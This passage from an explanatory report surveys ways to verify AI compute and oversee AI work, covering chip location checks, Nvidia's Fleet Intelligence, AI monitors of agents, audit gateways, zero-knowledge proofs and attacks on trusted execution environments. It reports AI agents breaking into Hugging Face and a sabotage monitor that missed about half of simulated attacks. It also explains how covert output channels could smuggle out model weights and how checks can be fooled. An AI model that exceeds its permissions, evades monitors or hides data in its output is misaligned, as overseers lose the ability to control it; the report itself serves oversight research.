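Government staff are a separate expense. The Chip Security Act is a bill that would make exporters verify where their chips are. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, estimated that the bill would cost BIS $12 million between 2026 and 2031, which would pay for ten extra employees. The estimate doesn't include what chipmakers and their customers would spend.

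The bill would allow site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signal checks. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that signal checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site relaying a report in MIT Technology Review. They are plausibly cheaper than inspections, at least, because an inspector has to travel to every site, while a server can test thousands of chips a day for almost nothing. Avellar would use signal checks as a first screen, followed by a video call or a visit when something looks wrong.

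The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were untested and might not be feasible. By then, Nvidia had announced a product that does part of what the bill would require.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 as an optional service for companies that run large numbers of its GPUs, and made it generally available for free in May 2026. Its main purpose is maintenance. A GPU that overheats or makes memory errors can hold up an entire job, so operators want to find it early.

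The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent records each GPU's power use, temperature, errors and workload, along with the condition of the links between GPUs, and sends the readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent can't change the server's settings. Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

Fleet Intelligence also uses the attestation features that Nvidia developed for confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust. Another Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values that approved firmware should produce, then returns a pass or fail result. The check runs once a day or whenever the operator requests it.

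Existing hardware supports only part of this. The service works on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation works only on the newer two. TRT World reported before the launch that Nvidia was looking for ways to support Ampere, the generation before Hopper, but Ampere is not on the published list. Software can work on installed chips only if they already have the features it needs.

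It is also unclear how Fleet Intelligence determines location. An Nvidia official quoted by TRT World said the software would estimate it from the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers, but Nvidia's technical description from May 2026 groups GPUs by site and doesn't mention signal delay. The method matters because an operator can enter a false address more easily than it can fake a fast reply.

Nvidia's monitoring service was optional at first, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia later had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to scarce chips.

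On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a wider requirement for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States. They will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Nvidia also promised to visit customers after delivery. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain how auditors would verify location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply.

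Nvidia told reporters that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool reached that number within a year of its first announcement, which is the best evidence that software can spread quickly. But the number is still a small share of the chips in use, since Nvidia's own cloud fleet has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. It also does not show how much smuggling the tool prevents, because the companies most willing to enrol are probably the least likely to smuggle.

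Fleet Intelligence can't disable a GPU. Jacobs describes this as a deliberate choice, meant to calm fears that Nvidia had built in a remote off-switch. It makes the tool useless for stopping a chip that turns up in the wrong country, but it also limits the harm from a false alarm, which leads to a phone call or an inspection rather than a ruined accelerator.

### What a chip's location doesn't reveal

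A chip can be where its owner promised and still be used by someone the export rules were meant to exclude, because a company in a restricted country can rent computing power over the internet without importing chips. The US Commerce Department announced a rule on this kind of remote access on 16 November 2026, two weeks before Nvidia's announcement.

Avellar therefore treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of the work as separate things to verify. Exporters can search company records for hidden owners before a sale, but that doesn't reveal who uses the chips a year later. They can also compare a customer's stated purpose with its known business. A property company that orders thousands of GPUs for medical research should attract attention. These checks run on ordinary office computers and need no special feature in the chip.

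GPU readings help a little. An idle GPU isn't training anything, and heavy use across many linked GPUs may indicate a large training run. But a model that designs medicines and one that designs poisons could use the same power and produce the same heat. A flexHEG device would give a regulator more detail about the computation, but not about how people used the finished model.

### Software that monitors AI models

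Finding out what a model is doing usually means reading its work. Developers can use other AI models to do the reading, and those models run on ordinary accelerators.

OpenAI changed its monitoring after its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' chain of thought and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff then have to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

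Under this rule, staff must pause an agent if they can't tell what it is doing, so uncertainty leads to a safe result. The rule still depends on people following it, and OpenAI says it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

OpenAI also says that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. With that much warning, a 30-minute decision would have been fast enough, but an agent that needed only ten minutes to do serious damage could finish before anyone stopped it. The claim also concerns an attack that OpenAI had already studied, and recognising a known attack is easier than catching a new one.

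Anthropic described its automated monitoring in a report on the risks of its Claude Opus 4.6 model. The system looks for sabotage and other misbehaviour, and it can flag a suspicious action, delay it and alert a person. In Anthropic's tests, the monitoring missed about half of a set of simulated attacks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. If the system had used a custom chip, Anthropic might have had to wait for the next generation of the chip to fix the faults.

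A company can also stop an agent without controlling the chip it runs on. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the business software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs to reach other systems. The agent's model may keep running, but it can no longer use those credentials to open the customer database or send a payment. This works only for systems that check the blocked credentials, so an agent that had stolen a different password might still get in.

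### What monitoring costs to run

The monitors take up computing power that a developer could otherwise use for research or sell to customers. For each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes, a language model performs about two operations for every parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model. A monitor as large as the model it watches would therefore roughly double the number of operations if it read everything once, and a monitor a tenth of the size would add about 10%.

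Developers can reduce this by monitoring in stages. Suppose a monitor one-fiftieth of the model's size reads everything, then sends the most suspicious 1% to a second monitor as large as the model:

2% for the small monitor + 1% for the large monitor = 3% extra

This is an illustration, not a figure from either company. The actual cost could be higher if the monitor writes out its reasoning or rereads an agent's whole history after each step. The cost per token could also be lower than the operation count suggests, because accelerators process input text more efficiently than they generate output.

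In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, 3% is 3,000 accelerators, which would cost more than $110 million at $37,500 each. That is far more than the cost of the servers for a worldwide location check. Monitoring the content of a model's work can therefore be expensive even though it needs no new chips.

Custom hardware wouldn't remove this cost, though. Guillotine's detector would also need computing power, as would a monitor whose use a guarantee processor had verified, and the special hardware would be an additional expense.

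New accelerators make a monitor cheaper to run without any redesign. If developers use the same chips to run larger models, they may need larger monitors too, so the percentage overhead may not fall, but the monitor can still keep up with the model. A guarantee processor that encrypts traffic for one generation of accelerators may be too slow for the next, in which case its designers would have to start again.

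### Trust in the chipmaker and the operator

One objection is that the safety of ordinary hardware still depends on trusting the companies involved. Location checks and Fleet Intelligence rely on keys and firmware from the chipmaker, and the developers' monitors rely on the developers themselves.

The keys matter because signal delay measures the distance to whatever device signs the reply. If an attacker extracts a chip's key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign replies for a GPU in Beijing. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by physical characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised GPUs it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. It would be much harder to tell apart many thousands of GPUs of the same model while someone tries to imitate one.

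The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof features in the chip, but supports them because the tamper-proof features need much more research and the software could deter smugglers in the meantime. The checks are also harder to defeat across many chips. Someone with ten smuggled chips might extract ten keys, but a data centre with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 keys, unless the attacker found a shortcut that worked on all of them. IAPS expects that location checks combined with a chip register would be impractical for most attackers other than governments to evade. That is enough for a campaign against smuggling but not for a treaty between rival states, whose governments might still evade the checks.

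Nvidia has unusual influence over its own system. It makes the chips, holds the root of trust, runs the service that checks the signatures, and earns money from the customers it is checking. An independent auditor could run the landmark servers, so that nobody had to trust Nvidia for the timing. Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit such auditors, but no scheme exists yet. The auditor would still have to trust the key inside the chip. FlexHEG has a milder form of the same weakness, since outsiders could at least inspect the guarantee processor's design.

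An operator who changed the agent might also be able to send false readings while the GPU continued to pass its integrity check. Nvidia says the GPU signs the measurements of its firmware and configuration, but doesn't mention a signature on the ordinary readings of temperature and workload.

Developers' monitors depend the most on the developers' good faith, but that dependence often does the least harm. If the danger is a model that acts against its developer's wishes, the developer and the regulator both want the monitor to work. OpenAI, for example, didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face. A developer might still weaken a monitor that raised too many false alarms or delayed a product, but it wouldn't have the same reason to defeat the monitor that a smuggler has to hide a chip.

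A developer that wants to break a rule can switch off its monitor. Running the monitor in a trusted execution environment would show outsiders that the developer had loaded it, but the developer could still run another copy of the model without the monitor.

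## The case for add-on devices and simple trusted machines

A developer that secretly runs a second, unmonitored copy of a model still has to use accelerators, memory and network cables. A separate device attached to that equipment could record the extra activity even if the developer controlled all the software. Supporters of add-on devices would leave the fast, complicated AI chip unchanged and trust a device small enough for every party to inspect.

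The accelerator itself is a poor place to put that trust, because it has tens of billions of transistors and its design is a trade secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues of ways to check that nobody has sabotaged a chip during design or manufacture. The survey found no single technique that gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could alter the chemistry of a few transistors or swap one piece of silicon inside the package, and no software update would undo the change.

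Add-on devices could also cover accelerators that lack useful security features. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think measures outside the chip might do this, but leave open whether such measures would always work. Covering these accelerators would help if rival states signed a treaty at short notice, when their data centres were already full of chips from several manufacturers.

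### Attaching a device to an existing server

The simplest add-on device measures an accelerator's power use from outside. To detect more about the accelerator's work, a device needs access to the data, and Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to provide that access.

| Add-on | Data it can reach | How an owner might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Card in a spare expansion slot | The accelerator's memory, if the chip allows direct access | Unplug the card, or alter a part between it and the memory so that it receives false data |
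| Replacement network card | Everything the server sends to other servers through the card, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Fit an ordinary card instead, or keep secret work on links that bypass the card |
| Replacement management controller | Power use and other readings from the circuit board, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Feed it false readings, since the main data doesn't pass through it |
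| Enclosure around a server tray or rack | None, but it protects the devices inside | Break one enclosure to reach every accelerator in it |

The expansion slots often exist already. Each tray in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 linked accelerators, has eight slots for storage drives, and operators may not use them all. Nvidia also lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's memory directly. But its confidential-computing mode blocked this access when Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, so a card that relied on such access might need Nvidia's help.

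The network card is the best placed of the three devices, because data must pass through it to reach the wider network. Amazon already fits its own network cards in NVL72 systems, which suggests a third party could do the same. But an H100's links to neighbouring accelerators can carry 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as its connection towards the network card. Accelerators in a rack can therefore do a lot of work together without sending data through the card. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and software, which would be expensive to replace.

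The management controller is a small computer that handles a server's power and other basic functions. In many newer servers it is a plug-in module, so a technician can replace it without changing the whole circuit board. It has little effect on the accelerator's speed, which makes it an easy part to modify.

An owner can detach any of these devices more easily than they can remove a circuit inside the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could regularly send a signal that all is well, and inspectors could investigate any accelerator that stopped sending it. As with the integrated version, a promise about future use would also need an enclosure that disables the accelerators.

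Few of these devices exist. According to the forum essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but none was still active when the essay appeared. The essay attributes this to high costs and weak commercial demand. Two start-ups are working on related products. Tamper Sec is developing physical defences for existing servers, and Earendil is developing a device that would destroy hardware as soon as somebody tampered with it. The essay found little public information about how secure either product is. It cites an estimate that deploying retrofitted flexHEG parts would take two to four years if integration goes smoothly.

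### Recording the work and repeating some of it

An add-on device can be much simpler if it only records what happened, and the records are checked later. In a method that Petrie and Aarne take from Shavit, the device copies the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores a hash of each copy. During an audit, the developer produces the full copies, along with the code and data used to get from one to the next, so that an auditor can rerun that part of the computation. The developer can't substitute a false copy, because its hash wouldn't match the stored one.

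*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes recording network traffic. Tamper-evident taps would log random samples of the data entering and leaving every accelerator, or every server. An auditor would work out from the declared program what that data should look like and compare it with the samples. If the taps could also send data into the cluster, the auditor could have the cluster fill most of its memory with random numbers and prove that they were there, which would leave little room for a hidden model at that moment.

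The auditor doesn't have to repeat everything. Suppose the developer divides its record into a million segments, and 1% of them are false. A segment chosen at random has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance of finding at least one false segment among 300 is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The auditor has repeated only 0.03% of the work. Even with 100 million segments, 300 checks would be enough, because the number needed depends on the share of segments that are false, not on the total.

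An auditor needs many more checks to catch rarer cheating. If 0.1% of the records are false, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding one. If one in a million is false, the auditor needs about three million checks for a 95% chance. Sampling therefore works well for catching a large secret training run, which uses a noticeable share of a data centre, but poorly for a single forbidden answer.

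The developer also has to commit to the whole record before it learns which segments the auditor will choose. The auditor must be able to recognise a false segment, which is difficult because accelerators round numbers as they add them, so adding in a different order can give a slightly different result. If the auditor accepts small differences, a dishonest developer can use them to hide some things.

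*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how sampling, like flexHEG's operation counts, could help show that no forbidden training run took place. The developer would record what every chip had done, and an auditor would rerun parts of the work to confirm that the record was accurate and left too few spare chip-hours for such a run. But the auditor needs a data centre where it can trust the results and the developer can trust that its secrets won't leak, which the paper calls "a tall order."

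### A gateway neither side has to trust

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. They would put a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. For outgoing data, it would work roughly like this:

1. A component called an active warden overwrites parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, such as padding and arbitrary connection numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the developer can't send a code through their timing.
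2. A processor that the auditor relies on computes a hash of the packet's contents.
3. The hash travels to the auditor along a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter, which simply divides the light, gives the developer a copy. The developer can then confirm that only hashes are leaving.
4. The developer stores the original data. The auditor can later pick any hash and require the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

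The warden needs random numbers for some connections, because an outsider could hijack a connection if its numbers were predictable. If either side chose the numbers alone, it could use them to send messages. So each side's device commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two. Both sides can use splitters to check that the warden inserted the right result.

The best argument for add-on devices is that each side can supply the processors it relies on and check the other side's output, so neither has to prove that a complicated chip is free of back doors. The rerun might work similarly. Cankaya and colleagues suggest running it on the same type of accelerator the developer used, with similar taps to control everything that leaves the verification cluster.

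The largest remaining leak is the text that AI models produce. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, and the auditor has to tolerate some rounding differences, so a developer could hide information in the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at 0.1 bits per token after checks. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

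That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This estimate is for a case where every GPU is serving customers and the developer controls all the answers. A developer could almost eliminate this leak by running its models so that the same input always gives exactly the same output. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released software for doing this in 2026. By faking breakdowns, a developer could send out only about a thousand bits a day.

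The gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret work out, but it wouldn't prevent the work. If the result was short, such as whether an attack plan would succeed, even a tiny leak would be enough to get it out. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no information left by radio, through the power lines or as changes in heat.

Nobody has built or tested the gateway in hardware. A Python simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. But other researchers have built wardens that work at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration device in a few months.

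Their design covers traffic at the edge of the data centre. Hashing the data that accelerators exchange during training would reveal more, but Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, know of no published design that does this as the data passes through the network. They describe a system by Jin and colleagues that has run on real models. It commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), then reruns random samples in trusted hardware. This added 11–36% overhead to training and, for a model with 14 billion parameters, required 179–304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. The recording method therefore works in research software, but this version still relies on a trusted chip for the rerun.

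### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid even that, because the auditor checks the developer's mathematics instead of repeating the work.

The developer first commits to the model's weights so that it can't change them later. It then rewrites the calculation as equations and proves that its hidden values satisfy them. Most of the calculation is matrix multiplication, in which each result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets an auditor verify such a sum without adding it up. In each round, the auditor sends a random number, and the developer's reply halves the size of the problem. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a false total would almost certainly fail. For functions that don't reduce to sums, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

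These proofs are very expensive to produce. Xia and colleagues measured the costs on Nvidia A100 GPUs, using a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Work proved | Input length | Time to prove | Compared with doing the work normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of the model reading a prompt | 1,024 tokens | 33.6 seconds | 341 times as long |
| One layer of the model reading a prompt | 2,048 tokens | 47.8 seconds | 249 times as long |
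| One fine-tuning step | 64 tokens | 38 seconds | About 5,000 times as long |
| One fine-tuning step | 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | About 11,100 times as long |

The model has 32 layers, so a proof for the whole 2,048-token prompt would take about 25 minutes. The fine-tuning method trains only a small addition to the model. Even so, at 5,000 times the normal computation, proving one day of an accelerator's work would occupy the same accelerator for nearly 14 years.

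Sampling helps, but perhaps not enough. Suppose a developer commits to a million equal segments of a training run and proves only 300 of them. At 5,000 times the normal cost, the proofs would still take:

0.03% × 5,000 = 1.5 times as much computing as the training run

Ten million shorter segments would reduce this to 15%, but the developer would have to make and store more commitments. Xia and colleagues list the overhead of constant commitments among the unsolved problems.

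Some companies report much lower overhead. Attestable says on its blog that it can prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on one H100. The claim hasn't been peer reviewed. If it is correct, proofs of the answers a model gives customers are much closer to practical use than the measurements above suggest, though proofs of training would still be far from practical.

Specialized chips are an obvious way to make proofs faster, and researchers have designed many. But only three of the 20 accelerator designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed had been tried on neural networks, and those networks were older image-recognition types. A faster circuit for one step also may not speed up the whole proof much. One system made the sumcheck step about eight times faster, but the full proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster.

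Proof methods also change so quickly that a custom chip may be out of date before it ships. Xia and colleagues therefore see promise in programmable designs and in using GPUs and TPUs for the calculations. Sometimes an ordinary GPU with more memory is enough. A fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model was too large for a 40-gigabyte GPU but finished on an 80-gigabyte one.

If the supplier of a custom proof chip went bankrupt, the developer could still produce equally valid proofs on other machines, only more slowly.

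A valid proof can still mislead. Gong, Liu and Li found that a provider can keep a model's apparent size while choosing weights that make most of the calculation trivial, and the proof will still pass. Proofs also don't cover work that the developer didn't mention. To rule out such work, an auditor would need network taps or an accurate register of chips.

### Warhead inspections and 1970s processors

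Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They need to confirm that a warhead is real before its owner dismantles it, but they must not learn how it works. Past treaties between the United States and Russia mainly covered missiles and bombers, partly because nobody could verify the dismantling of warheads without revealing design secrets, as *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* explains. The last of these treaties, New START, has since expired. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), no nuclear arms control agreement is now in force anywhere.

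Researchers have tried to solve the problem with an information barrier, a computer that analyses radiation from the warhead and shows only whether it passed. The warhead's owner worries that the device might secretly send design information to the inspectors, who worry that it might have a hidden switch that lets a fake warhead pass. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that devices relying on software and electronics could fail in either way.

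Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted device. Most designers had aimed for simplicity, but few had achieved it, and one system ran Windows XP.

Kütt and Glaser built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its full circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. It is also very unlikely that its designers hid a back door in it to cheat on a warhead inspection, since nobody had planned one yet. The processor is also so slow that it leaves little room for complicated hidden software.

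The device first measures gamma rays from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It sorts 262,144 detections into 12 energy ranges and stores the counts as a template. It then does the same for the object under inspection and calculates:

χ² = sum over the 12 ranges of (measured count − template count)² ÷ template count

If the template has 10,000 counts in one range and the new object has 10,100, that range adds 1 to the total. A count of 10,500 would add 25. The object passes if the total is below a limit both sides have agreed on. In tests with weak radioactive sources, the Apple IIe detected subtle differences in two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser didn't test it on real warheads.

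Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) continue in this direction in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, which describes a proof of concept made from separate analogue parts. It counts only neutrons within chosen energy ranges, so it collects less information that could leak. Another approach is to keep modern electronics and test them more thoroughly. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) tests a radiation detector connected to a small Linux computer using fuzz testing, in which testers try many varied inputs and look for unexpected behaviour.

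### Why a data centre is harder to inspect than a warhead

Speed is the most obvious difference. Kütt and Glaser expect a warhead inspection to produce about 2,000 detections a second, which an Apple IIe can handle. A modern network card can receive 100,000 bytes in one clock cycle of the Apple IIe's 6502 processor. Any device that hashes this traffic has to be a fast modern chip, with all the trust problems that old processors avoid.

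A warhead also stays the same during an inspection, and both sides can agree on a genuine one for comparison. Developers constantly change their models and training methods, so an auditor has no template for a permitted training run and has to understand the program or repeat part of it.

Add-on devices can't monitor servers that inspectors don't know about. Secret stocks are also a problem in nuclear arms control, but AI chips are far more numerous than nuclear weapons and have many ordinary uses. The United States and Russia had about 13,000 nuclear weapons between them in 2019, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of those chips to an owner, but had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly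 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

Old, simple processors might still be useful for the parts of an inspection system that don't need to be fast, such as choosing 300 segments to check, counting the votes for a rule change or comparing a few hashes. These jobs take very little computing power, so a chip with a few thousand transistors could plausibly do them, while faster machines handled the traffic and each side checked the other's output. Nobody seems to have built such a combination for a data centre.

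## Whether special hardware is harder to defeat

Nobody can yet test directly whether purpose-built hardware is harder to defeat, because no guarantee processor or Guillotine machine has been finished. But researchers have spent years attacking the trusted execution environments in ordinary processors, and governments have built or required oversight functions in telephone equipment. These histories show that protected hardware can fail because its design contains a flaw, its owner interferes with it, somebody sets it up wrongly, or every unit shares one weakness.

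### What a trusted execution environment assumes

Most of the recent findings concern cloud-computing products, mainly AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX and SGX. SEV-SNP and TDX protect a virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents, from the company running the server. They are meant to prevent outsiders from reading or changing the customer's data and to ensure that the attestation report describes the machine accurately.

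According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, customers still have to trust AMD to have kept back doors out of the chip, protected its root keys and written firmware without exploitable flaws. They must also trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack the chip. In a cloud, the host is usually the company whose software the product is supposed to keep out.

This compromise makes sense for someone renting from a large cloud provider, which has little reason to send technicians to attack its own customers. It works much less well for a regulator checking the machine's owner.

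### Physical interference by the owner

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes a physical attack on server memory carried out for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools. Researchers had previously described such attacks as expensive laboratory work, and the paper cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment. The team extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that were reported as fully trusted and up to date, and could then use the keys to sign false reports. It also recovered secret keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

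Other teams spent even less. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, says the device for its 2025 attack, Battering RAM, costs less than 50 euros. Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for an earlier attack by the same team, but the underlying hardware was still exposed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026) reported an attack with a device that costs under $200. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the machine. The processors don't guarantee freshness, meaning they can't verify that the data they read is the latest version. On Intel TDX, the researchers gained full control of protected virtual machines and could forge attestation, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The effect on AMD's product was more limited.

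The TEE.fail result matters most for AI oversight because it extended to Nvidia's confidential computing. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running unprotected GPU work. They didn't have to break the GPU because the check depended on the processor beside it, which they had already defeated. A regulator relying on the same arrangement could have received a valid signature for unprotected work.

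Intel and AMD responded similarly to these attacks. Intel said that Battering RAM and the related WireTap attack fell outside the protection it promises for its memory encryption, and that it wouldn't list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It pointed to an optional integrity feature on newer chips that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised users to find out who physically protects the machines they rely on. Intel (2025) kept this position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Both companies said much the same about DDRop.

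These answers are fair to cloud customers, because the makers had warned them. They also mean that a regulator can't rely on today's server processors alone to withstand physical tampering by an owner with a soldering iron.

The weakness came partly from a commercial decision. Intel's older SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but protected only about 512 megabytes. The server version covers up to a terabyte, but Intel weakened the protection to reach that size. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel has discontinued the older version, partly for performance reasons, and concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes isn't realistic as of 2026. A guarantee processor could probably do better, because it needs little memory of its own and so could use the stronger encryption. The accelerator beside it would still have a large, fast memory that is hard to encrypt.

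A purpose-built enclosure also has a better chance of detecting interference. Ordinary servers are designed to let technicians remove memory, so removing it may leave no trace. A sealed enclosure can record the intrusion or destroy its keys. But a custom design's small size can also be a weakness. Ansari doubts that Petrie's 40,000-transistor security blocks leave enough room for the defences that smartcards and payment terminals have needed against power measurement and voltage faults.

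Neither kind of hardware is easy to repair after a successful physical attack. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't fix the memory encryption in current processors by updating their microcode, the processor's low-level instructions. Fixing it requires a new processor. If attackers learned to open a custom enclosure without triggering it, inspectors would have to replace the enclosure and perhaps the accelerator sealed inside.

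A stolen key doesn't compromise a whole fleet, though. An attacker can use it to sign reports for work on any machine, but Sakurai points out that the maker's certificate ties the key to the identity of one chip. If reports from 10,000 machines carried that chip's identity, a regulator with a register would notice. The fleet's owner would need a separate key for each registered chip it wanted to impersonate.

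### Design flaws found after manufacture

Attacks that use only software are a greater threat to a large fleet, because the owner can run them on thousands of machines without opening any of them.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked the part of AMD's design that was supposed to limit the damage from old flaws. On earlier AMD chips, someone who broke an outdated version of the firmware could steal the signing key and then claim to be running the newest version. AMD's answer was to give each version its own key:

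1. The chip holds a root secret that only its first boot code should be able to read.
2. The boot code applies a one-way function to the secret many times, producing a chain of values. Each value is easy to calculate from the one before it, but nobody can work backwards.
3. Newer firmware receives a value from earlier in the chain. It can calculate the keys of older versions, but older firmware can't calculate the newer keys.

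The scheme fails if anyone obtains the root secret, since every later value follows from it. Shen and Qin used only software to extract the secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They could then forge a valid report for any firmware version. AMD had briefly acknowledged one of the underlying flaws in 2021 without giving technical details, but nobody publicly showed that it could be exploited until 2026. The flaw is in boot code that nobody can change once the chip leaves the factory.

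Many other flaws are easier to fix. StackWarp, which The Hacker News reported in January 2026, let a malicious host interfere with programs inside protected virtual machines on five generations of AMD processors. Two more attacks became public in November. *SKYFALL* describes a data leak from protected virtual machines, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a failure that also let the host change data and forge reports. The repair dates below come from AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, The Hacker News, and Shen and Qin.

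| Finding | Guarantee that failed | Made public | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Integrity | January 2026 | AMD dates the microcode for its newest server chips to July 2025, and some firmware for embedded chips to February 2026 |
| Milan root secret | Attestation | May 2026 | Firmware can't replace the boot code in existing chips |
| Skyfall | Secrecy | November 2026 | AMD dates its microcode to August 2026, and planned to give server makers firmware in November |
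| Mior | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | November 2026 | AMD dates its own firmware to August 2026, and planned to give server makers firmware in December |

AMD had a fix for StackWarp ready about six months before the problem became public. For Mior, the server makers' firmware was due about four months after AMD's own, and customers would then have to install it. Relying on customers to install it is a problem for oversight, because the owner may prefer the old version.

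A custom device could have fewer design flaws, because engineers can check a small circuit more thoroughly than a server processor. But fewer people would be looking for the flaws that remained. Shen and Qin tested a processor and circuit board that were both sold commercially, as any university could. A treaty device might never be on sale, and an intelligence service that found a flaw in one could keep it secret for years.

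Flaws in special hardware might also take longer to fix. A large chipmaker has a security team, a reporting process and millions of customers demanding fixes, while a firm that makes 50,000 guarantee processors might have a few engineers. If five of seven governments had to approve each update, they would have to agree that the flaw was real before anyone could fix it.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the White House announced Clipper, a chip designed by the United States government. It would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA), while letting police with legal authority listen. Use was voluntary, and AT&T built the chip into a device for securing ordinary telephones.

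Each chip had its own secret key, which the government split into two parts and gave to two federal agencies. A call worked roughly like this:

1. The two telephones agreed on an 80-bit key for the call.
2. The sender's chip encrypted that key with its own secret key. It added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting alterations.
3. The chip encrypted this 128-bit package, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, with a key common to all Clipper chips, and sent it ahead of the conversation.
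4. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call unless the checksum was right.

Police who intercepted the call could open the package, read the serial number and ask the two agencies for their parts of the chip's key. They could then recover the key for the call.

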